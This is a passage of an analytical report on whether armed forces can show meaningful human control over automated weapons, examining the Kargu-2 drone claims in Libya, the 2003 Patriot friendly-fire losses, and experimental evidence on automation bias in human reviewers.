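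Press reports supplied details that the evidence lacked. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had "attacked soldiers", but then added "if confirmed". Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* cited the UN report for the possibility that a drone had killed people "without any humans consulted prior to the attack", though the panel had mentioned neither deaths from such a drone nor whom its operators consulted. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) said that a drone had "autonomously attacked soldiers", then quoted its own expert, Zachary Kallenborn, as saying that nobody knew whether it had been used autonomously to attack people.

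One error came from a misread pronoun. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons were proving effective against Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, and that "these suffered significant casualties", even when they relied on optical sensors to avoid jamming. "These" refers to the air-defence systems, but an article in The Verge, which Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* for the Red Cross's legal casebook, applied the phrase to Haftar's forces. The article was otherwise cautious, and noted that the panel had not said outright that autonomous machines killed anyone.

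Other writers read the panel's text more carefully. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) called the episode a "possible use". Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the panel had not said how independently the drone acted or how much control people had over it (quoted in *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, a New York Times article copied on News Sniffer). Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies, but does not state" an autonomous attack that harmed someone.

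The Turkish side denied it. Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the manufacturer STM, insisted in remarks carried by The EurAsian Times that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment. In STM (2026), he celebrated the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by a swarm of twenty Kargus. His denial may still have been true, since the software may have changed in the meantime and "fully autonomous" may not exclude a human operator. Defence Industry Europe's *STM conducts Türkiye’s first live-ammunition swarm UAV test* describes an earlier test in which a swarm under one operator attacked on a single command.

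Kallenborn told The Verge why outside observers could not tell whether the drone was used autonomously: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." If he is right, a video of the attack would be equally likely in either case, so it would not help investigators decide between them. They would need the drone's software settings and a record of its communications.

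The panel had much better evidence in other parts of its report. It required several indicators before it reported that a ship had broken the embargo. To show that the cargo ship Bana had taken weapons to Tripoli in January 2020, it calculated that almost 33 hours of the voyage were unaccounted for, and cited a fuel receipt from Tripoli port and the testimony of three crew members. In its paragraphs on the Kargu-2, the panel gave no comparable evidence of how anyone used the drone, probably because it was investigating arms deliveries, and delivering a Kargu-2 broke the embargo regardless of its settings. An assessor should judge as "not established" both the claim that the drone attacked people autonomously in Libya and the Turkish claim that an operator was in control.

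### Evidence that exists but is secret

An armed force may reply that it has the evidence but cannot publish it, sometimes with good reason. If the army in the invented case published its timings, an enemy would learn that jamming the radio link for a few seconds makes an attack unstoppable. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems operating outside human control, concludes that public sources alone cannot give high confidence because many of the most telling traces, such as internal logs, are not public. Investigators of a strike have the same difficulty when the armed force holds the operator's screen recording, although the study was not about weapons.

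Secrecy is only one reason evidence can be missing. The army may be withholding a recording, or it may never have recorded its operators' screens, although it could have. Or the record may have been impossible to obtain, for example because the drone had no radio link and its memory burned up on impact.

An independent examiner, cleared to see secret material and not answerable to the force or its suppliers, could settle much of the first case. She could check that the recording is genuine and belongs to this attack, and compare the timings with the trials. She could then publish a verdict on each condition without revealing the figures, though the public would still have to trust her. She would need to search the files herself, since a force that chose what to show her could leave out the unfavourable parts.

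If the army never made a recording, the assessor can at least establish that, and the army could then no longer suggest that secret proof exists. Interviews and new trials might fill part of the gap, but they would give weaker evidence than a recording of what happened during the attack. If nobody could have obtained the record, trials are the main substitute, and the verdict on that attack may permanently remain "not established".

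The reason for a refusal to disclose also affects what an assessor may infer from it. The UN panel on Libya asked the Kazakh airline Azee Air for the papers of flights suspected of breaking the embargo. The airline supplied them for nine flights out of about a hundred. The panel said that any airline should have such papers readily available, and it counted the thin documentation among its grounds for suspicion. An army has better reasons for secrecy than an airline. It might withhold a recording that proves control as readily as one that disproves it, so its refusal to publish the recording is weak evidence either way. The refusal is stronger evidence if the army regularly publishes footage of its successful strikes, or if it won't show the recording even to a cleared examiner, because the risk of informing the enemy then explains the refusal less well.

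### Who should have to prove what

Whoever claims control should bear the burden of proving it. An armed force decides what its systems record and keeps the records, while outsiders usually cannot obtain the systems or the records. If people presumed control whenever evidence was missing, a force would also have a reason to record less, because a recording could only damage a claim they already accepted.

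There are serious objections to requiring armies to prove that a person could have stopped each attack. Armies do not have to prove that each rifleman could have held his fire, and it may seem arbitrary to ask more of them because a computer was involved. Proof about every attack would be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. The requirement would also burden governments that answer questions about their strikes the most, since those that say nothing would avoid it.

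The comparison with the rifleman is weaker than it looks. People know from long experience that a soldier with a rifle can usually decide not to shoot, so control is likely even before anyone looks at the evidence. Nobody has comparable experience with an operator who has ten seconds to judge a picture, or with a reviewer who approves targets from a computer's list. If trials and audits provided that experience for a particular system, assessors could reasonably ask for less evidence about each attack. The complaint about cost and unfairness is stronger. It is a reason to limit how much proof assessors demand, for instance by examining a random sample of attacks, but it does not make an unsupported claim more likely to be true.

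The same rule applies to critics. Anyone who says that a drone in Libya hunted people on its own has to prove it, and a lack of proof that an operator was in control is not enough. In a criminal trial, prosecutors should have to show that the operator could have changed the outcome, especially when the army holds the recordings she would need to prove that she could not.

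## What happened when Patriot missile crews were said to be in control in 2003?

The best public evidence about how people control an automated weapon in combat comes from two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Soldiers were at the consoles both times, and the Pentagon required such systems to operate under "positive human control". Investigators had witness statements and recorded data that outsiders rarely see, although the American boards classified their full reports.

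The fullest account of why the crews fired is *Patriot Wars* (2017), in which John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system. He had warned the Army about Patriot long before the war, so he has a stake in being proved right, and the official inquiries are a useful check on his account.

### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

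Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system classifies a target but launches only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it launches unless the operator stops it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the switch to automatic as trading control to the computer. The operator can still abort a missile in flight.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when commanders would accept enormous risks. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where it has many more chances to mistake one object for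 another. Once switched on, its automatic mode also gives operators few points at which they can influence the computer's decisions.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Hawley's early studies supported this caution because the algorithms were "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. But in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to direct each step of the engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Scientists soon questioned how well Patriot had worked against the Scuds, but according to Hawley, the Army came home very confident in it.

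### Warnings before the war

Reports from the Gulf War, which Hawley calls anecdotal, also said that Patriot had nearly attacked friendly aircraft after misclassifying them in automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley reviewed the research on people who supervise automated machines and concluded that the Army was "headed for trouble". He warned the people developing the system and its training, but this had no effect. He also set out the argument in a working paper. After the 2003 losses, a warrant officer who had helped to investigate them told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

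Outsiders cannot easily check that remark. The version that Hawley and colleagues published in 2005 already discusses the 2003 losses, so it cannot show what the 1992 draft predicted. Hawley (1994) did at least raise the subject nine years before the war, in an Army publication titled *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's own operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Software updates did not fully solve the problem, and the operators' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but never tested whether they could. Meanwhile, it reduced their training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews.

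Hawley also criticizes his own profession. His team reviewed about twenty years of official human-factors assessments of Patriot, which were supposed to examine how well soldiers could use the system, and found no discussion of whether operators could still supervise it effectively. The Army had received Hawley's informal warnings and some worrying test results, but no warning from the specialists whose job was to give one.

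### The Tornado

In 2003, Patriot crews had the job of stopping Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings on what happened next.

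Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw a symbol indicating that one was coming straight at them. The battery then sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew launched a Patriot missile, which killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

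The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was flying nearby. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

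The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had held their fire, it believed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the symbol and the unanswered query both pointed to a missile, and the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the symbol had been right, they might have been killed while they waited. The crew may have had enough time, but they lacked relevant information and an adequate understanding of how the system could go wrong, which is enough to contradict a claim of meaningful human control over this attack.

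In his 2007 report, Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. He does not explain the figure. He gives it as an example of how quickly crews must respond to ballistic missiles, although the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The British board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, so its estimate of a minute seems better founded. The two times may also have been measured from different starting points.

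The public accounts also do not establish what the crew physically did. The board wrote that the crew launched the missile, but did not specify the operating mode. Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's use of automatic mode, in which the crew would only have had to allow the launch.

Officials disagreed about how much to blame the aircraft's equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament there was no single cause. The British board's findings support him, since it also faulted the classification criteria, the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the route planners had given the aircraft.

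### The "second look" and the F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley infers that commanders wanted a "second look" at a target before Patriot attacked it.

Under this arrangement, returning a launcher to ready would fire it if the computer had already found a target, so an order that sounded like preparation could start an attack. The arrangement seemed to restore human control because nothing would launch unless a person acted first.

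On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that he had said in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns.

By Hawley's account, a Patriot radar then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw the batteries' engagements, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer already had a target, so the first available launcher fired without a further command. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure what it meant.

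The missile was a PAC-3, the newest type, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker on the final approach. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, but White's aircraft was nearby, and the PAC-3 hit it.

On this account, a log would have shown an order from headquarters followed by a launch, much as it would have if the director had authorised the attack. An investigator would have needed the batteries' mode settings and the director's own explanation to learn that he had not meant to fire. He had the authority and a working way to keep the launchers on standby, but he did not understand what his order would do, so he affected the outcome without deciding to use force.

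Central Command described a different sequence of events, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). A battery mistook White's aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also marked the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for it and the troops it was protecting. The matching reports made operators at all three sites "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

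Hawley's accounts are not fully consistent either. In 2007 he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version than to the false track he described in 2017. The public evidence does not establish whether the radar misidentified the aircraft as a missile or reported a missile where there was nothing.

If Central Command was right, the director meant to fire but had false information. The second battery's report seemed to confirm that information, but it was weaker evidence than an independent check, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake. If Hawley was right, the director did not mean to fire at all. Neither account supports a claim of meaningful human control, but they suggest different remedies. A better IFF system might help when a radar has mistaken a friendly aircraft for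 a missile, but it would do little about a false track, because there is no aircraft to answer the query.

### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. The board believed enough evidence was available after the launch for him to abort the missile.

Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. He saw the board's reasoning as obvious hindsight bias, since signs of a mistake are much easier to recognise once everyone knows there was one. He argued that in both accidents the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged it and with a common but mistaken belief in the system's reliability. He also doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

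This dispute is partly about whether the director still had effective control after the launch. If his screen still showed a ballistic missile, he would have had to disregard an apparent threat to American troops to abort. Hawley's objection is plausible, but he does not report what the screen showed, how many seconds remained or whether an abort command would have worked in time. The public evidence does not establish that the director had effective control after the launch.

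There is also some evidence against his claim that crews only did what they had been taught. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, apparently a copy of an NBC News report, mentions that Central Command's investigation found violations of standard launch procedures. But Central Command gave no details, so outsiders can't tell who broke which procedure, or whether following it would have saved White.

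In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Her statement is compatible with Hawley's account if the director's superiors rejected the board's recommendation. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. In an MIT thesis on the Tornado loss, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) aims to explain why each decision seemed reasonable at the time and warns that many investigations end once investigators have found an operator to blame.

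### What "positive human control" meant in practice

Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the requirement for "positive human control", and that it had little influence on how the Army developed or used air and missile defences. In his experience, decision makers, developers and users confidently claimed to have met the requirement even when that meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

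His evidence for how officials used the term is personal experience, and he does not name an official or quote a document that claimed positive human control for Patriot. But the official findings support his description of the crews. The Army board's classified report, in extracts that Hawley quotes, criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Ministry of Defence summary describes the Tornado battery's crew as "fully trained" but similarly criticises their training for not focusing on recognising false alarms, so soldiers could meet the Army's standard and still be unable to question the computer.

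In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) study air-defence failures that brought down civilian and military aircraft, including failures involving Patriot. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, armed forces left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles" and unintentionally set them up to fail. They want operators to have information, understand the system and be able to scrutinise its decisions. The Army had not trained the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to scrutinise the system's decisions.

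### The Defense Science Board's different emphasis

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, viewed Patriot more favourably and judged its missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board cautioned that investigators often lacked enough data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

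Patriot's errors look rare as a share of coalition flights but common as a share of Patriot engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. But of the eleven Patriot engagements US units carried out, two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare error could account for a large share of the launches. A crew responding to a supposed missile needed to know how often such alerts were false, and the error rate per flight would have been little help in judging that.

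The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was the encrypted IFF system, which had performed "very poorly" in the war and in many earlier exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second was that air-defence units did not share enough information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The third was that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks but not to skies full of friendly aircraft.

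The British board and the Defense Science Board treated automation and training as one group of causes among several, while Hawley treats them as the main causes. The boards' explanation seems better supported for the Tornado because, by the British board's reasoning, a working IFF reply alone would have prevented the attack, even with the same crew and software. Hawley's explanation is more persuasive for the F-18 if his account of the order to bring launchers to ready is correct.

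They also differ on the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, and in 2007 Hawley cited its conclusions in support of his own. By 2017 he was less optimistic. He wrote that people are so poor at watching an automated system and intervening when it fails that expecting them to do it reliably is in many respects unreasonable. He still supported automation because human operators could not cope with a large number of ballistic missiles arriving at once. But he wanted commanders to reserve it for situations that required it, and crews to have enough expertise to know when to doubt it.

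### What the Army changed

After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, first responded by barring them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

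The Army later made more lasting changes. Hawley considers the most important to be accepting that the system is not always right. The Army also added oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught operators how to query the computer's classifications. It tried out a new battalion-level coordination centre, hoping that a larger team with a better view of the airspace would make sounder decisions than two people in a van.

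The Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In 2005 and 2006, one unit prepared to test new software intended to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley's team, which helped evaluate the test, saw soldiers complete the scheduled training without reaching the required performance. During the test, simulated friendly-fire losses and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent".

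Because of poor preparation, nobody could say how many of the errors came from the software and how many from the crew, so the test could not show that the new arrangements worked. Yet Hawley writes that the request to release the software to Army units mostly left out the problems with training and human performance and included the usual assurances that all was well. In 2017 he reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

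## Why is an ineffective human check counted as a working safeguard?

The US Army counted on Patriot operators to catch the computer's errors without ever testing whether they could. Anyone who makes such an assumption when judging a weapon's safety gives its operators safeguard credit, the reduction in risk that an assessment attributes to a safeguard. The operators may actually reduce the risk by that much, by less or not at all.

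Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and an army attacks every target that its reviewer approves. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors leaves 10 wrong attacks. One who catches 10 per cent leaves 90. In general:

wrong attacks = recommendations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

An assessor can easily mistake a reviewer's overall accuracy for her catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations she refuses. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and she approves them all, the army can truthfully report that she is 90 per cent accurate, although she catches no errors. The army can also show that she was on duty and had finished her training. To measure her catch rate, someone has to insert known errors among the recommendations and count how many she refuses. That takes effort and may produce an unwelcome answer, so it is tempting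 to assume a figure instead.

### When a second reviewer adds nothing

Suppose the army adds a second reviewer, who also catches 90 per cent of errors. The first reviewer lets 10 wrong targets through. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second catches 9 of those, which leaves one wrong attack. But her 90 per cent rate may not hold for the errors her colleague missed. If she approves whatever her colleague has approved, she catches none of them, and 10 wrong attacks remain.

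A second reviewer may add nothing even if she never defers to anyone. Suppose 90 of 100 wrong targets are obviously civilian and the other 10 look exactly like army trucks on the screen. Two careful reviewers using the same display will both catch the 90 and miss the 10. Each would score 90 per cent when tested alone, so separate tests would not reveal that they miss the same targets. The army would have to test them together to find this out, or try to prevent it by giving one of them a different source of information, such as a report from a soldier who can see the vehicle.

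Overestimating a reviewer's catch rate and wrongly assuming that a second reviewer is independent are mistakes that compound. If a system proposes 100 wrong attacks, an assessor who assumes two independent reviewers, each with a catch rate of 90 per cent, expects one to go ahead. If one reviewer really catches 10 per cent and the other defers to her, 90 will go ahead.

### How false credit can raise the risk

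Armed forces use estimates of risk to decide what to allow, so misjudging how many errors a human reviewer catches can affect other decisions. Suppose an army accepts at most 10 wrong attacks per 1,000 recommendations. Its software proposes only armoured vehicles as targets and is wrong 2 per cent of the time, so without a reviewer there would be 20 wrong attacks per 1,000 recommendations. The army adds a reviewer, assumes she will catch 90 per cent of the errors, and expects 2 wrong attacks.

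That is well below the limit, so the army lets the software propose lorries as well, which raises its error rate to 10 per cent. The army now expects 10 wrong attacks. If the reviewer actually catches only 10 per cent of errors, there will be 90 wrong attacks, more than four times as many as the original software would have caused unchecked. The reviewer did not cause the extra attacks, but the army would not have widened the target category without the credit it gave her.

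Counting an ineffective reviewer as a safeguard can also justify less testing. If an army wants an error rate of at most 1 per cent after review, and assumes its reviewer catches 90 per cent of the software's errors, the software can be wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. Under the rule of three, about 30 representative trials without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the software meets that limit. If the reviewer catches only 10 per cent of errors, the software can be wrong no more than about 1.1 per cent of the time, and the army needs about 270 such trials.

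Faster operations lead to more wrong attacks. If the army doubles the number of recommendations, the 90 wrong attacks become 180, even if the reviewer works as well as before. She may well do worse if she has half as long for each target.

The numbers are invented, and armed forces rarely publish the reasoning that would show how often this happens. Patriot may be an example. Its standby procedure seemed to ensure a second look at each target, and that may have made it seem safe to leave batteries in automatic mode.

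### What Skitka's students caught

Psychologists have measured how well people check a machine, though mostly with students. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft. They steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events, each requiring them to press a button. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

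Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, they thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so overconfidence in it does not explain these errors.

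These results imply that the students caught about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors, or 47 per cent, but made mistakes on about 5 of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly. They got 88.67 events right, compared with 88 if they had followed the aid every time, so their checking reduced the total number of errors by only about 6 per cent. For a weapon, an assessor should count the two kinds of mistake separately, because refusing a lawful target loses a military opportunity, while approving a wrong one may kill civilians.

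The aid was still useful, since students without it got only 83.68 of the 100 events right on average. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports in its abstract that participants without automation did better than those with it. In the NASA report, they did better on the events where the aid failed, but not across all 100.

Skitka then tested obvious remedies on 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told they must, and some were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the order to verify nor the prompt made a measurable difference. Students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training),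 but they missed just as many unannounced events.

A second crew member made no measurable difference either. Across all crews, students missed about 31 per cent of the unannounced events. If people working alone missed that many, pairs of independent observers should have missed about 10 per cent, a difference large enough to show up among 96 crews. But the second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more.

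The exact figures probably do not apply to trained crews. The students had about ten minutes' practice and only course credit at stake, and soldiers who know their equipment should do better. But the students could check every instruction against a gauge or map that was never wrong, and people who review targets often have nothing that reliable.

Professional pilots make the same kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, so an operator may sincerely report a check she never made.

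### From nine countries to West Point

In a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

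People in the study changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was an estimated 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity may make people more willing to follow a machine, which is a reason to doubt that a short introductory course will make soldiers better reviewers. But Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so their figures cannot be used to work out how often people catch a machine's errors.

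Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice about an aircraft that participants could have identified for themselves, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, and members of the public did so 18.2 per cent of the time. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

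In the study, a cadet who misidentified the aircraft at the start and then heard the same wrong answer from the AI had no reason to switch. The study did not count this as automation bias, but in a real review the wrong target would have been approved. The study therefore does not show that cadets catch 92 per cent of a machine's errors.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials. This figure is based on 516 trials, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice, so it probably includes many cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. It is therefore weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice.

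Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" (8.5 per cent) as when they heard that its testing was unfinished (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. The cadets' response was reasonable, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. If reviewers in an armed force react similarly, telling them that software has passed its tests will make them less likely to catch the errors that the tests missed. An assessor who treats testing and human review as independent safeguards would then overestimate how much protection they provide together.

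Of these experiments, the one at West Point had the participants most like trained military crews, and it suggests that military education may help. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets differed from the public in other ways, including skill at the task. They correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

The experiment may also have made checking easier than it is in practice. Cadets chose an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas someone reviewing a list of proposed targets usually sees the machine's answer first. The AI's advice was also wrong about half the time, which gave the cadets good reason to be suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

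People also seem to defer more when the evidence is unclear. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in uncertain images. When a robot then disagreed at random, participants reversed their judgements. A reviewer may therefore be least able to resist a wrong recommendation when the evidence is poor, which is when the software is probably most likely to make one.

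### Attention, time and the cost of refusing

Real reviewers have to stay alert for much longer than participants in an experiment. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes monitoring as the part of supervision that people find hardest to do well over time, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Suppose one recommendation in a thousand is wrong and a reviewer sees fifty on each shift. She will see a wrong one about once every twenty shifts, and if she misses it, she may never find out. A trial in which one target in ten is wrong will probably overstate how well she does on the job.

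Time pressure makes checking even harder. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which combined tighter time limits with more heavily obscured aircraft. The time reviewers had for each machine-generated target in Gaza and Iran is disputed, but the share of errors caught in a trial with a minute per target is poor evidence of how many reviewers would catch in ten seconds.

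Laboratory studies also leave out what may happen to a soldier who refuses. Suppose a reviewer expects nine times as much trouble for rejecting a real enemy as for approving a civilian. If she considers only her own interests, she will approve a target unless she is more than 90 per cent sure that it is wrong. At 80 per cent, she would still approve. More training in recognising targets would not solve this, because she already suspects that the target is wrong.

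### Green's objection to requiring human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring people to oversee these algorithms can cause harm, because people generally cannot provide the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials feel safe adopting software they might otherwise have rejected, and its makers and users can avoid responsibility for the harm it does. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the decision.

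For weapons, this would mean an army could not cite a human reviewer as a reason to use targeting software until it had measured what errors the reviewer catches. Public review would be harder to arrange than for civilian software because much of the evidence would be secret.

Green's argument depends on what the army would have done without the reviewer. If it would have rejected the software or kept to a narrower target category, false confidence in her has made things worse. But if it would have used the software in the same way without her, even a reviewer who catches 10 per cent of the errors prevents some wrong attacks. Commanders desperate for targets in the middle of a war may well use the software with or without a reviewer, while a ministry deciding whether to buy a new system has more opportunity to refuse.

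### Would the machine do better alone?

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, takes a more radical view of people's failings in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, while real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry. He cites an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. He also describes a 1993 experiment in which naval air-defence officers judged approaching aircraft in a realistic simulation. The officers gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions, and the experienced officers were as biased as the trainees.

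Heller argues that people who supervise autonomous weapons trust the machine too much or too little and cannot stay alert for long periods, among other weaknesses. He says better technology will make this worse, because people check reliable machines less carefully and nobody can follow a large, fast swarm. He therefore wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before the fighting starts, people would choose a lawful target or type of target and confirm that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. They would have time to think and would not be under fire.

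Much of Heller's argument holds up if we credit human checks only for their measured effect. It fits the result from Skitka's students, who added less than one correct response in a hundred to what the aid would have achieved alone. A machine may also make fewer errors than a soldier, and an army could test that for a particular weapon and setting. But Heller's broader claim that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than people do is a forecast.

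He is too pessimistic about training. Skitka's results support his claim that warnings to verify a machine's decisions do not prevent overtrust. But teaching students how automation bias works cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, and the West Point results are at least encouraging.

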